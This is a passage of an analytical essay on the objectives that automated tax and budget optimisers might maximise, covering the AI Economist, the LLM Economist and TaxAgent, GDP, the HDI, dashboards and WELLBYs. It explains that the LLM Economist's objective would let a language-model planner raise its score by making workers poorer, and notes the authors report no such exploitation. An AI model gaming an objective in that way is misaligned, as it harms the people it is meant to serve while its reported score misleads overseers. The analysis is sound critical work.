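where N is the number of agents. The Gini index is the average gap between two agents' coins, divided by twice the average number of coins. Productivity is the total number of coins. The rest is algebra on these definitions and not a result that Zheng and colleagues report. Multiplying the two gives

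score = total coins − (sum of the gaps between all pairs) / (N − 1)

Now rank the agents from the poorest, i = 1, to the richest, i = N. An extra coin for agent i adds one to the total. It widens the gap with each of the i − 1 poorer agents by one coin and narrows the gap with each of the N − i richer agents by one. The weight on agent i's coins is therefore

1 − [(i − 1) − (N − i)] / (N − 1) = 2(N − i) / (N − 1)

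With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. If the richest agent keeps another coin after tax and nobody else's holdings change, the gain in productivity and the loss in equality cancel exactly. Keeping the richest agent working can still raise the score, because each coin the planner collects in tax and shares out adds one point. In Saez's terms, G is zero for the richest agent, so the planner should raise as much money from that agent as it can. In a country of millions, the weights decline smoothly, from 2 for the poorest person to 1 in the middle and 0.2 at the 90th percentile.

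The weights depend only on rank, not on how far apart people are. With three people the weights are 2, 1 and 0, so a coin for the poorest person counts as much as two coins for the middle person, whether the middle person has 11 coins or 90. This can lead to results that few egalitarians would want. In the earlier example, three people consume either X = (10, 90, 100) or Y = (30, 40, 100). X scores 110 and Y scores 100, so X ranks above Y, as it does when consumption is added up, although the sum of logarithms and maximin both rank Y higher. Y is slightly more equal, at 0.59 against 0.55, but this does not make up for its smaller total.

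Amartya Sen proposed a very similar formula in 1976 to adjust national income for inequality, so rank weights are not an eccentric choice. But a ministry that adopted such a formula should know that it is choosing these weights.

The formula also leaves out effort. An agent that already has 1,000 coins and earns another 10 by building a house gains about 2.0 units of utility from the money but loses 2.1 from the work, so it is better off resting. Yet unless that agent is the richest, the house raises the planner's score. This objective counts leisure only as a loss, so it would not penalize a tax system that kept exhausted people at work.

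### Weights that change with income

The utilitarian objective does include effort, but it violates the Pareto principle because its score can fall when one agent becomes better off and nobody becomes worse off. This can happen because the weights depend on income and always add up to one. Suppose a poor agent has an income of 10 and a utility of 2, and a rich agent has an income of 100 and a utility of 10. The poor agent's weight is 10/11 and the rich agent's is 1/11, so the score is 2.73. If the rich agent's income doubles and its utility rises to 14, while nothing changes for the poor agent, the weights become 20/21 and 1/21. The score falls to 2.57 because the rich agent's high utility now counts for less in the average.

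The LLM Economist, by Karten and colleagues, gives a language-model planner a similar objective with a worse flaw. The planner can raise its score by making a worker worse off. Its objective is the sum of u/z over all workers, where u is a worker's utility and z is income before tax. If one worker's income falls from 20 to 10 and her utility falls from 3 to 2, her term in the sum rises from 3/20 (0.15) to 2/10 (0.20).

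This happens whenever income falls by a larger percentage than utility, which is common if each extra dollar matters less than the last. The tax rebate makes it worse because a worker who hardly works still receives an equal share of everyone's taxes, so her utility can be positive. If her utility is 2 and her income before tax is 0.1, her term is 2 / 0.1 = 20, which is more than the combined terms of 99 workers at 0.15 each.

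The ranking of policies also depends on where the utility scale starts. Subtracting 2 from every utility would not change anyone's choices, but the same loss of income would then reduce the worker's term from 0.05 to 0, so the score would now fall.

Both objectives seem to come from a misuse of welfare weights. In Saez's method, the weights apply to small gains and losses around the current situation and stay fixed while the planner compares two policies. If the worker's weight stayed at 1/20, her loss would lower her term from 0.15 to 0.10, as it should. The planners instead recalculate the weights after each policy changes people's incomes, so they can raise their score by changing the weights.

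Karten and colleagues do not report that their planner exploited this flaw. The shares of workers in each pre-tax income bracket stayed stable during their run, which suggests that the planner was not making people poorer to raise its score. Because of the flaw, though, a higher score in this simulation does not necessarily mean that people are better off.

### Planners built from language models

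The LLM Economist uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, for both the planner and 100 workers. The workers' skills are based on American census data. Each worker has a short written biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. The planner can change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points once every simulated tax year. It proposes new rates after reading a text that lists past rates and their scores, rather than by updating its network as the AI Economist does.

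With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than the actual US rates, and taxes that the researchers label as Saez's scored 114% higher. The planner did worse than these taxes in both main comparisons, although the paper's abstract says that it improves on Saez's solutions. The planner did contribute to the higher-scoring rates, which the researchers found by starting from its solution and making small changes.

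In the version with seven brackets, workers also lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes. The language model infers their dissatisfaction from their biographies, and a tax rate one bracket away from what a worker wants halves her utility. Political opinions about tax therefore become part of the welfare that the planner maximises. A founder who resents a tax counts as worse off than a teacher who pays the same amount willingly, so the planner has a reason to cut the founder's taxes. Many people would say that such preferences should be expressed through elections rather than included in a welfare function.

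Karten and colleagues also simulated elections in which workers chose the planner each tax year, after the candidates had published their tax plans. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. This exploitation of the minority emerged without the researchers programming it. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and the welfare score jumped when a good plan won and drifted when a poor one did. However, the voters were copies of one language model playing roles, whereas the Democratic AI project trained a planner on the votes of human players.

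The planner in *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has no stated objective. It is a language model that sets taxes for 50 simulated households over 120 months. Its instructions are to "build a society that you consider best for society", and they list recent figures for equality and productivity, which is a strong hint about what to aim for. The researchers scored the results by equality times productivity. On that measure, TaxAgent did about as well as the US federal tax and the Saez taxes for the first 40 months and better after that. Because the planner's goal was not specified, nobody can say how it would trade equality against output in a situation the experiment did not cover, or whether a different language model would make the same trade.

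The comparison with Saez is doubtful for another reason. The general formula for Saez's taxes in the paper's appendix contains no welfare weights, and a stronger response to taxes leads to higher rates, not lower ones as in Saez's own formula. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it did not test his taxes. TaxAgent's definition of equality gives the richest of the 50 households about 1% of the poorest household's weight, while the AI Economist's gives it zero, so the two scores are nearly the same in practice.

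Gasztowtt and colleagues likewise had a language model choose policies based on a description of the problem and the results of earlier attempts. They tested this in three small games in which agents do badly as a group if left alone, for example by harvesting too much. The language models needed far fewer trials than the AI Economist to find good policies. This would help any government that wanted to run many simulations, since the agents must relearn after every policy change.

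The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones now exist. More capable models seem to help. When Karten and colleagues replaced Llama with GPT-4o, the planner's score rose from 90% to 98% of the best possible. But the score is still the sum of u/z, so a better model only gets closer to the maximum of a formula that can reward making people poorer.

### From the simulation to a country

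Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each new policy. This is partly right. If a new tax makes it worthwhile to shift income between years, the agents can discover this even if nobody has done it before.

But a model can be wrong for reasons other than Lucas's objection. The researchers designed the world in which the agents adapt, and chose the agents' tastes, skills and aversion to effort. They set these so that incomes would roughly resemble the American distribution of 2018, but the agents still respond to taxes much more strongly than Americans do. Their estimated elasticity is more than twice the top of the range for the United States, so tax rates that suit them would probably be too low for Americans.

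The agents also cannot emigrate, hide income, set up a company or train for a better job. Their taxes fund only equal cash payments, so the planner never has to choose between a clinic and a tax cut. Zheng and colleagues say clearly that their results are not ready for use as real policy.

Language-model agents may be more exposed to the Lucas critique than the AI Economist's agents, because language models learned how workers behave from text that people wrote under past tax systems. If a radically new tax would change people's behaviour in ways that nobody has written about, these models have little basis for predicting the change. A written biography makes a simulated worker sound realistic, but the worker's plausible opinions about tax are not evidence of how many hours a real person would work.

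The simulations give different results even for an economy without taxes. In the AI Economist, abolishing taxes always gives the highest productivity, because agents keep everything they earn. In TaxAgent, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the lowest, with unemployment above 10%. The two papers measure productivity slightly differently, and TaxAgent's economy, unlike the AI Economist's, includes prices, wages and household spending. Still, a government that wanted to know whether a tax cut would raise output could get either answer, depending on which simulator it chose.

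Only the 2020 version of the AI Economist included a test with people. Zheng and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the building game in groups of four for a bonus that depended on their utility. On equality times productivity, an AI-designed tax did about as well as Saez's taxes, whereas the AI planner had done 16% better among simulated agents. On a utility score weighted towards poorer players, the AI-designed tax beat all the alternatives. For the human game, the researchers turned off trading, which they could not make easy enough to use, and divided the income thresholds by three because people earned less than the agents did. People also blocked each other's way to the wood and stone, or trapped each other in corners, which the simulated agents had not learned to do.

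## National income, composite indices and dashboards as measures of well-being

The designers of the simulated economies knew every agent's utility because they had written the formula for it, but a finance ministry has no such formula for its citizens and has to work with published statistics. The obvious candidate is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a quarter or a year. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but do not count its flour separately. They also count public services, which have no market price, and value them mostly at what they cost to provide.

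### The origins of GDP

In 1932 the US Senate asked for estimates of national income, a measure closely related to GDP. *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains that Senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending to end the Depression and needed better data to direct it. The economist Simon Kuznets managed the work. In his 1934 report to Congress, he warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income" (quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, 2026). PRIME's *Origins of National Income* reproduces one of his examples of a bad inference, that a country with twice another's income must be twice as well off.

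Kuznets wanted a measure of national income closer to welfare, and in 1937 he proposed subtracting armaments and other spending that he regarded as a disservice. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes the economist Diane Coyle, who explains that his proposal failed because the president would soon want to know how much the economy could produce, and did not want a figure that fell when the government bought weapons. Kuznets's version would also have required someone to decide what counts as a disservice, and people with different views of military spending would have subtracted different things.

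### GDP as an objective

If a ministry told an automated system to maximise GDP, the system would favour a subsidy for paid childcare over an equal payment to parents who stay at home, even if the families preferred the payment. This is because GDP includes paid childcare but not the care parents give their own children. If two neighbours who look after their own children each pay the other €15,000 a year to swap, GDP rises by €30,000, although the children get no more care.

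GDP also gives no value to free time. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) put French GDP per person in 2005 at 67% of the American level. But averaged over the whole population, including children and pensioners, the French worked 535 hours a year and Americans worked 877. If the French had worked American hours at the same output per hour, their GDP per person would have been about 10% above the American figure. A system that maximised GDP would treat French holidays as lost output.

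The effect of cleaning up pollution on GDP depends on who pays for it. If a factory pollutes a river and the government spends €10 million cleaning it up, GDP rises by €10 million. If the factory pays, the clean-up is a cost of production and GDP does not rise. Preventing the spill at no cost would not raise GDP either.

Sales of oil or timber raise GDP even though the country has less oil or forest afterwards. The latest international standard for national accounts, the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), partly corrects this by giving more prominence to net domestic product, which subtracts wear on machines and buildings and the depletion of natural resources. ISWGNA (2024), the working group of international organisations behind the revision, calls growth in net domestic product the "conceptually preferred measure of economic growth", to be used alongside GDP growth. The UN Economic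 and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) recommended the new standard to governments in June 2025. *The 2025 SNA and measuring well-being and sustainability* (Harper, 2025) gives 2029–30 as the target date for putting it into practice. The new standard leaves unpaid household work to separate, optional accounts.

GDP is also the same whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026). In Atkinson's formula, this corresponds to an η of zero. The 2025 standard calls for statistics that break down household income, consumption and wealth by income group, so a ministry could apply a different η to official data.

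A ministry could avoid some of these problems by using other measures from the national accounts. IPSP (2026) argues that household income and consumption track economic welfare more closely than GDP does, but that economists and journalists rarely use them. Disposable income still omits free clinics, but adjusted disposable income, which Harper also lists, includes public services such as health care.

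### The case for GDP

GDP is published every quarter, but *Counting What Counts* (2026), the report of the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, acknowledges that several of the indicators it recommends arrive two to four years late. An automated system that adjusted taxes using data that old would repeat the late reactions that Friedman criticized, with even longer delays.

GDP is also fairly hard to fake. Statisticians can calculate it from what firms produce, what people earn and what buyers spend. The three totals should agree, so a government that invents growth has to make all three match. Some still do. The economist Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their growth by about a third. But outsiders can at least check GDP figures against other evidence, which is harder to do with answers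 to a survey question about trust in the civil service.

The best argument for GDP is that it is correlated with much of what people want. Richer countries can afford hospitals and schools, and their people tend to live longer. Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP per person and their own much broader measure of welfare across 13 countries.

The correlation with income is less reassuring for an optimiser than for someone comparing Malawi with the United States. The richest of the 13 countries had more than 64 times the income of the poorest, and almost any sensible measure would correlate with income across that range. In the typical country, the two measures still differed by about 35%. A ministry chooses between budgets that might change GDP by half a percent, so differences that hardly affect the correlation can easily change which budget is better.

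### A year of life in units of consumption

Jones and Klenow imagine a person, whom they call "Rawls", who will live a whole life as a random person in France. They ask what percentage of American consumption would make life as a random American equally good. Despite the name, the calculation is closer to Harsanyi's approach, because it averages utility over everyone and does not focus on the worst off.

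In its simple form, the answer λ comes from

log λ = u × (e − e_US)/e_US + log(c/c_US) + (v − v_US) − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the utility of leisure and σ is the spread of (log) consumption across people. The four terms cover longevity, consumption, leisure and inequality. The longevity term also needs u, the utility of one year of life in the country concerned:

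u = 5 + log c + v − ½σ²

with American consumption set to 1. French people live 80.1 years and Americans 77.4, a difference of 3.5%, and u for France is about 4.3. Longer lives are therefore worth about 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, as much as a 16% increase in consumption.

Jones and Klenow also did a more detailed calculation that uses household surveys and adds a term for unequal working hours. The table shows their results as a running score.

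| France, with the United States at 100 | Score |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67 |
| Consumption instead of GDP | 58 |
| Adding longer lives | 67 |
| Adding more leisure | 73 |
| Adding more equal consumption | 81 |
| Adding more equal working hours | 92 |

Without an adjustment for the age of the population, French consumption was 60% of the American level. France's figure rises from 58 to 92 entirely because of factors that GDP omits.

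Jones and Klenow's measure is a much better objective than GDP, and its assumptions are explicit. It assumes that everyone in every country has the same preferences. It also treats time without work as leisure, so an unemployed person who would rather have a job counts as resting, as in Woodford's model of recessions. Jones and Klenow acknowledge that it omits illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

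The result also depends on the 5 in the formula for u. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American would be worth $6 million, a figure in line with studies of how much people pay to avoid risks. If they had used $3 million, France would have scored roughly 85.

Jones and Klenow's welfare measure gives a year of life less weight in a poor country, because the utility of a year, u, rises with consumption. As a result, short lives lower Malawi's score by about a third and South Africa's by over 40%, even though life expectancy was 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa. They say that this effect "seems extreme" for the poorest countries. They also tried valuing each lost year at the American level of u, which makes the poorest countries look much worse off. Both versions use the same data and utility function, but the first is based on how much consumption an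 American would give up and the second on how much a Malawian would need to gain.

### The Human Development Index

The UN Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. It combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the method in use since 2010, the health score is (life expectancy − 20)/65, so it is 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85. The income score uses logarithms and runs from $100 to $75,000 of national income per person. The education score averages two measures of years of schooling. The index is then

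HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The three dimensions have equal weights, but the formula also fixes how large a fall in income an extra year of life expectancy offsets. That amount is $55 per person per year in a poor country with a yearly income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60, and about $6,000 in a rich country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80.

Martin Ravallion, a longtime World Bank economist, objected to these implied prices soon after the 2010 revision. He pointed out that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still improve its HDI with modest economic growth. In the example, growth of a little over 6% would offset a one-year fall in life expectancy. Poorer countries would need less growth, and the implied price of a year of life falls to zero as income approaches $100.

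A lower price in dollars is not absurd in itself. The poor country couldn't spend $6,000 per person on anything, and its citizens would give up less money for an extra year of life because they have less. But the HDI also puts a lower price on the year as a share of income, at 5.5% in the poor country and 10% in the rich one. Nobody at the UN chose those percentages, which follow from the minimums of $100 and 20 years on the index's scales. The consequences are worst if an aid agency uses the index to divide money between countries, since it would count an extra year of life as worth the same in both countries while treating over 100 times as much income as a fair exchange for it in the rich one.

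Jeni Klugman and others who worked on the Human Development Index (HDI) replied in 2011 that it describes what people are able to do and does not measure their welfare, so its implied ratios between income and years of life are not the value of a life. That defence is reasonable when the HDI is only published as an annual table. It would not help if a ministry used an optimiser to maximise the HDI, because the optimiser would trade years of life for income at exactly these ratios.

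In any index that rises when one of its components rises, a small loss in one component can be offset by some gain in another, and the ratio of the two is an exchange rate. GDP uses market prices as exchange rates and zero for everything without a price. The High-Level Expert Group describes the equal weights of indices like the HDI as "essentially arbitrary" and lists several alternatives. Statistical methods can derive weights from patterns in the data, for instance by giving more weight to indicators that move together. Crime might then dominate the index of a government that happened to collect three crime statistics and one health statistic. Panels of experts can also set weights, though the result depends on who is on the panel. Surveys and regressions can estimate what the public prefers, including from how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

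### Capabilities

Amartya Sen objected to measuring well-being by either income or satisfaction. In a 1979 lecture he argued that what matters is what a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. He called these real opportunities capabilities. A person who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but has the option to eat. A wheelchair user may need a much higher income than her neighbour to get around the same city, so the same income can leave her with fewer capabilities.

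The difference between what people do and what they could do matters most when an automated system can use compulsion. Targeting the share of adults who attend evening classes gives the system an incentive to make attendance mandatory, while targeting the share who could attend gives it an incentive to open classes nearby and provide childcare. However, most statistics record what people did. The share of the rural population within 2 km of a road that is usable all year is one of the few indicators in the UN group's proposal that come close to measuring opportunity.

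Sen also refused to draw up a fixed list of capabilities with weights, because he thought each society should choose these through public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum published a list of ten and held that a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each. Her version is easier to program but also easier to reject, since a society may disagree with the list.

Sen had doubts about reducing human development to one number, but his friend Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani economist, persuaded him that only another single number could compete with GDP, and Sen helped him create the HDI. The same argument came up again in 2026. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the UN group's report and found that several commentators attribute GDP's influence to its simplicity and fear that policymakers will keep using it if the alternative is 31 indicators.

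### Dashboards in practice

In 2008 President Sarkozy of France asked Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on better measures of economic performance and social progress. In its 2009 report, the commission favoured a dashboard of separate indicators. In particular, it argued for measuring current well-being separately from sustainability, comparing the two to a car's speed and remaining fuel, which would be no use to the driver if added together on a single gauge.

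The comparison is a good one for a human driver. But driving faster burns more fuel, so a self-driving car's program needs some rule for trading speed against fuel when it sets the car's speed, even if the display shows them on separate gauges.

Governments that use dashboards have also added such rules. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index has 33 indicators, such as sleep, income and time spent with the community, and sets a sufficient level for each. People count as happy if they reach the sufficient level in about two-thirds of the weighted indicators. Bhutan has also screened new policies by having officials rate each one on some twenty criteria from 1 (harmful) to 4 (beneficial), where 3 means no effect. When they compare the total with the score of a policy with no effect, two benefits cancel out one harm, whatever the criteria are.

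New Zealand's Treasury maintains a dashboard called the Living Standards Framework. For the 2019 "Wellbeing Budget", ministers named five priorities, including mental health and child poverty, and asked departments to show how their spending proposals would serve them. The dashboard does not specify how much one outcome is worth relative to another, but the Treasury also gives departments a spreadsheet with dollar values for many social outcomes, which analysts could use to compare some of them when preparing a proposal.

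The UN group designed its dashboard for use in every country. Its 31 indicators range from household disposable income and healthy life expectancy to loneliness, homicides and the wealth share of the richest 1%. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which most governments already report on. The group says that some human rights violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and require commitments and safeguards instead. An optimiser would have to treat bans on such violations as constraints.

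The group also wanted a headline number to go with the dashboard, but its members could not agree on one and instead described two candidates. The first is household disposable income per person, adjusted up or down for inequality. If the adjustment multiplied income by one minus the Gini index, the measure would be almost the same as the AI Economist's equality times productivity, including the weights that depend only on a person's rank. The second also lowers the score when a country does badly on health, the environment or other dimensions. Estimates of what people would give up for a longer life already exist, but nobody has worked out the weights for some of the other dimensions.

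Governments are divided too. According to the United Nations (2026), a September paper summarising more than 160 submissions found support for no headline number, for a few and for a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution. Countries can use the dashboard in the meantime, and Mexico has already matched 21 of the 31 indicators.

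### What an optimiser needs from a dashboard

Suppose a ministry's dashboard has only two indicators, and its automated system has found four possible budgets.

| Budget | Income per person | Healthy life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| A | €30,000 | 66 years |
| B | €28,000 | 68 years |
| C | €25,000 | 69 years |
| D | €27,000 | 67 years |

The system can discard D, because B is better on both indicators. It cannot choose among the other three, because an instruction to "improve the dashboard" does not define a single quantity to maximise.

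Assigning weights to income and health would determine which budget is best. If the ministry values a year of healthy life at €1,500 of yearly income per person, B has the highest total. Moving from A to B costs €1,000 for each year gained, which is worth paying, but moving from B to C costs €3,000, which is not. A is best if the ministry values a year at less than €1,000, and C is best if it values a year at more than €3,000.

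With **minimum levels**, the ministry could require at least 67 years and then choose the highest income, which gives B. The rule still implies a price for health, even though the ministry never states one. Below 67 years, no amount of income can make up for a missing month, and above 67 an extra year counts for nothing. Raising the minimum to 69 years gives C, while at 70 no budget qualifies and the system needs another rule. Minimum levels alone are not enough to choose a budget, because if the ministry asked only for €25,000 and 66 years, all four would pass, including D.

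An **order of priority** could put health first and use income only to break ties. The system would then pick C, but it would also pick a fifth budget that gave people one more week of healthy life than C and cut their income to €10,000. Precise measurements of the first indicator rarely tie, so the other 30 indicators on a 31-indicator dashboard would hardly ever affect the choice.

Treating health differences of less than a year as ties is not a satisfactory fix, because it can make the ranking circular, as it was with Sher's libertarian weights. Suppose budget A has €30,000 and 67.0 years, B has €29,000 and 67.8 years, and C has €28,000 and 68.6 years. A beats B and B beats C on income, because each pair counts as tied on health. But C beats A on health, by 1.6 years.

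The ministry can also leave the final choice to legislators. The system would discard D and show them the other three options, along with what each extra year of healthy life would cost. They could pick B without saying what they would choose if that cost were different, which is how parliaments normally work. The system would then be an adviser, which suits Sen's view that the public should debate the weights.

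Discarding budgets that are worse than another on every indicator works less well with a longer dashboard, because hardly any budget is worse on everything. If the 31 indicators were unrelated and each was equally likely to favour either of two budgets, the chance of one budget being better on all 31 would be about one in a billion. Real indicators often move together, so the true chance is higher, but a search over thousands of budget lines would still leave far more options than a parliament could read. If the system picks ten of them to present, it needs a rule for choosing them, so the ministry again has to set weights, minimum levels or priorities.

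## Reported life satisfaction as the quantity to maximise

A ministry could ask people how their lives are going instead of choosing weights for 31 indicators. Someone who answers with a number from 0 to 10 has already applied her own weights to her health, income, marriage and commute. Some economists think governments should aim to raise these numbers. An optimiser would then have a single quantity to maximise, but its designers would still have to decide what a point on the scale is worth and whether a point is the same size for everyone.

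### The survey questions

Since 2011 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked a large sample of people four questions about their wellbeing, which HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists. The first, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", asks for a judgement of life as a whole. The second measures sense of purpose by asking how far people feel that what they do in life is worthwhile. The other two measure momentary feelings by asking how happy and how anxious people felt the day before. People answer each question on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely".

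The same person can answer some of the four questions favourably and others unfavourably. A woman who nurses her dying father may find her days worthwhile but feel anxious and sad, and rate her life at 6. A system that maximised how happy people said they felt yesterday would have a reason to arrange for someone else to nurse him, while one that maximised their sense of purpose might let her continue.

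HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, mostly uses life satisfaction, partly because most of the research does. For short-lived pleasures that hardly change how people rate their lives, such as a trip to the cinema, it suggests measuring how people feel at the time.

### Well-being as the goal of government

Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard, four economists who study happiness, argued in a 2020 article that well-being should be the goal of government. People want money, health and safety largely because these make their lives go better, so a government that pursues each separately has no way to compare them. A common unit would let it compare a mental-health service with a bypass. The four economists prefer life satisfaction to other measures because citizens judge their own lives, whereas with an index like the Human Development Index, whoever picks the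 components makes that judgement.

Using satisfaction data also avoids the need for people to predict what will matter to them. In an example from HM Treasury's guidance, customers of a British water company stated what they would pay to reduce the risk of sewage flooding their homes, and their answers implied a cost of about £101,500 per flooded property. The drop in life satisfaction among people whose homes had flooded implied a cost of about £145,000. The second figure is based on real experience, although other features of the flooded areas may explain part of it.

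Krekel and Frijters later wrote a handbook for policymakers. LSE, where both have posts, reports in *Placing wellbeing at the centre of government decision making* that the Treasury has taken up their recommendations. In a June 2026 exchange in parliament, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP argued that well-being predicts European election results better than the usual economic measures do.

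Maximising reported satisfaction leaves only part of the judgement to citizens. A citizen who rates her life at 7 has judged her own life, but not whether the government should maximise the sum of everybody's ratings. She may also care about things that do not affect her rating, such as whether courts treat strangers fairly.

### The price of a WELLBY

A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices.

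Suppose a £20 million programme raises the life satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.2 points for a year. It produces 2,000 WELLBYs, worth £26 million at the central value of £13,000 each, so the benefits exceed the cost by £6 million. At £10,000 each, the WELLBYs are worth £20 million and the programme only breaks even.

An automated system can divide a fixed budget by ranking programmes on how many WELLBYs each pound buys, which doesn't require a price for a WELLBY. It needs that price to decide how large the budget should be, or to compare WELLBYs with benefits measured in money.

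The lower value comes from health policy. The Treasury valued a year of life in full health at about £70,000 in 2019 prices. It assumed that people without health problems rate their lives at 8 and that a life rated 1 is no better than being dead. A healthy year is then worth seven points, which gives £10,000 a point. One small survey put the rating equivalent to being dead nearer 2, which would raise the value to about £11,700 a point.

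The upper value comes from a 2021 study by Daniel Fujiwara of how income affects satisfaction. He estimates that a 1% rise in income adds about 0.02 points on the 0 to 10 scale, which makes a full point worth about £15,600 at average earnings of £30,673. A weaker effect of income would make a point worth more, and many surveys that simply compare richer and poorer people find a much weaker effect. If 1% more income added only 0.003 points, the same calculation would give over £100,000. The £13,000 is the midpoint between the two rounded values, and the range around it is narrower than the disagreement about how much income affects satisfaction.

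These are still the official figures. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for assessing spending proposals, refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest value. When an MP asked Chancellor Rachel Reeves in June whether she planned to update that guidance, she mentioned the 2021 text and announced no revision. Analysts are meant to update the 2019 value themselves, multiplying it by the ratio of current prices to 2019 prices and by the same ratio for real GDP per person, raised to the power of 1.3. If prices have risen by 30% since 2019 and real GDP per person has not changed, a WELLBY is now worth £16,900. An automated system that compared this year's costs with the 2019 figure would reject some programmes that it should accept.

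The exponent of 1.3 is the Treasury's estimate of η, inequality aversion, and the Green Book also uses it to weight money. A pound for a group with half the national median income counts as 2^1.3 pounds, or about £2.46. A WELLBY, however, has the same value whoever receives it, so the objective is an unweighted sum of satisfaction. Raising someone's satisfaction from 2 to 3 counts as much as raising someone else's from 8 to 9, which a prioritarian would reject.

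Under the Green Book, officials use any such total only for a first ranking, and ministers then consider unpriced effects. In Britain, the WELLBY is therefore one part of the objective that advisers use, and nobody has yet had to rely on it as an optimiser's sole objective.

### Order and distance

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that the step from 3 to 4 on the life satisfaction scale is as large as the step from 7 to 8. Economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang object that the answers give only an order, so we know that "high" is better than "middle" and "middle" better than "low", but not by how much.

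Suppose half the people in one country answer "low" and half answer "high", while everyone in another country answers "middle". The table shows average happiness in each country under three ways of assigning numbers to the answers, all of which put "low" below "middle" and "middle" below "high".

| Values for low, middle, high | Half low, half high | All middle |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
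| 0, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 |

The first country ranks higher in the second row, but the second country ranks higher in the third. Collecting more answers on the same scale would not show which row is right.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, applied this reasoning to nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results with transformations they consider plausible. One of the nine matters for interest rates. In 2001 Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald used satisfaction surveys to estimate that one point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.7 points of inflation. That ratio depends on how far apart the survey answers are assumed to be, and so would any central bank's λ chosen from it.

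People who choose the same answer may also differ in how strongly they feel, as Bond pointed out in a Purdue University release (2019). Lang, who also wants to go beyond GDP, concluded in a Medical Xpress article (2019) that this should mean tracking suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage instead of happiness scores.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) give the most thorough reply in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. They score the unevenness of a scale from 0, when all the gaps between answers are equal, to 1, when a single gap accounts for the whole scale. The last two rows of the table both score 0.33. The two countries in this example tie when the gaps are equal, so even a tiny departure from 0 puts one ahead. If 60% of people in the first country had answered "high", that country would stay ahead unless the score exceeded 0.2.

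Kaiser and Lepinteur then ran experiments on how people use such scales, and found that many space the answers evenly or almost evenly and few space them very unevenly. They also reproduced 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter of the results could change sign if the spacing is uneven to a plausible degree, and about 60% could if any order-preserving scale is allowed, as Bond and Lang's strictest argument requires. Asking the question with a continuous scale gave almost the same results as the usual version, so differences in satisfaction among people who give the same answer seem to matter little.

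The estimated effects of unemployment and income on reported life satisfaction have fairly robust signs, which is reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy. An optimiser also needs the ratio of the two effects, which determines how much income would make up for unemployment. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this ratio can vary substantially even when the steps on the satisfaction scale are only slightly unequal.

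Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's satisfaction ratings with what they did next, using surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for between 20 and 34 years. People who gave lower ratings to their home, relationship, job or health were more likely to move, separate, quit or go to hospital by the following year. In nine of 12 comparisons, the single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status, although often only slightly. The chance of leaving a home, relationship or job also fell by a similar amount with each extra point, as one would expect if people space the points evenly.

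The even slope suggests that people use the scale evenly, but doesn't prove it. An uneven scale could produce the same slope if the relationship between true feelings and leaving curved in a way that offset the unevenness. The ratings also concern parts of life rather than life as a whole, though Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* mentions a 2001 study that linked lower ratings of life to a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

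Some researchers compare medians to avoid assuming how far apart the points on the scale are, because stretching the scale cannot change which of two medians is higher. But the median is as poor an objective for life satisfaction as it is for money, since it would usually stay the same if the least satisfied tenth of the population rose from 2 to 5.

### Whether two sevens are equal

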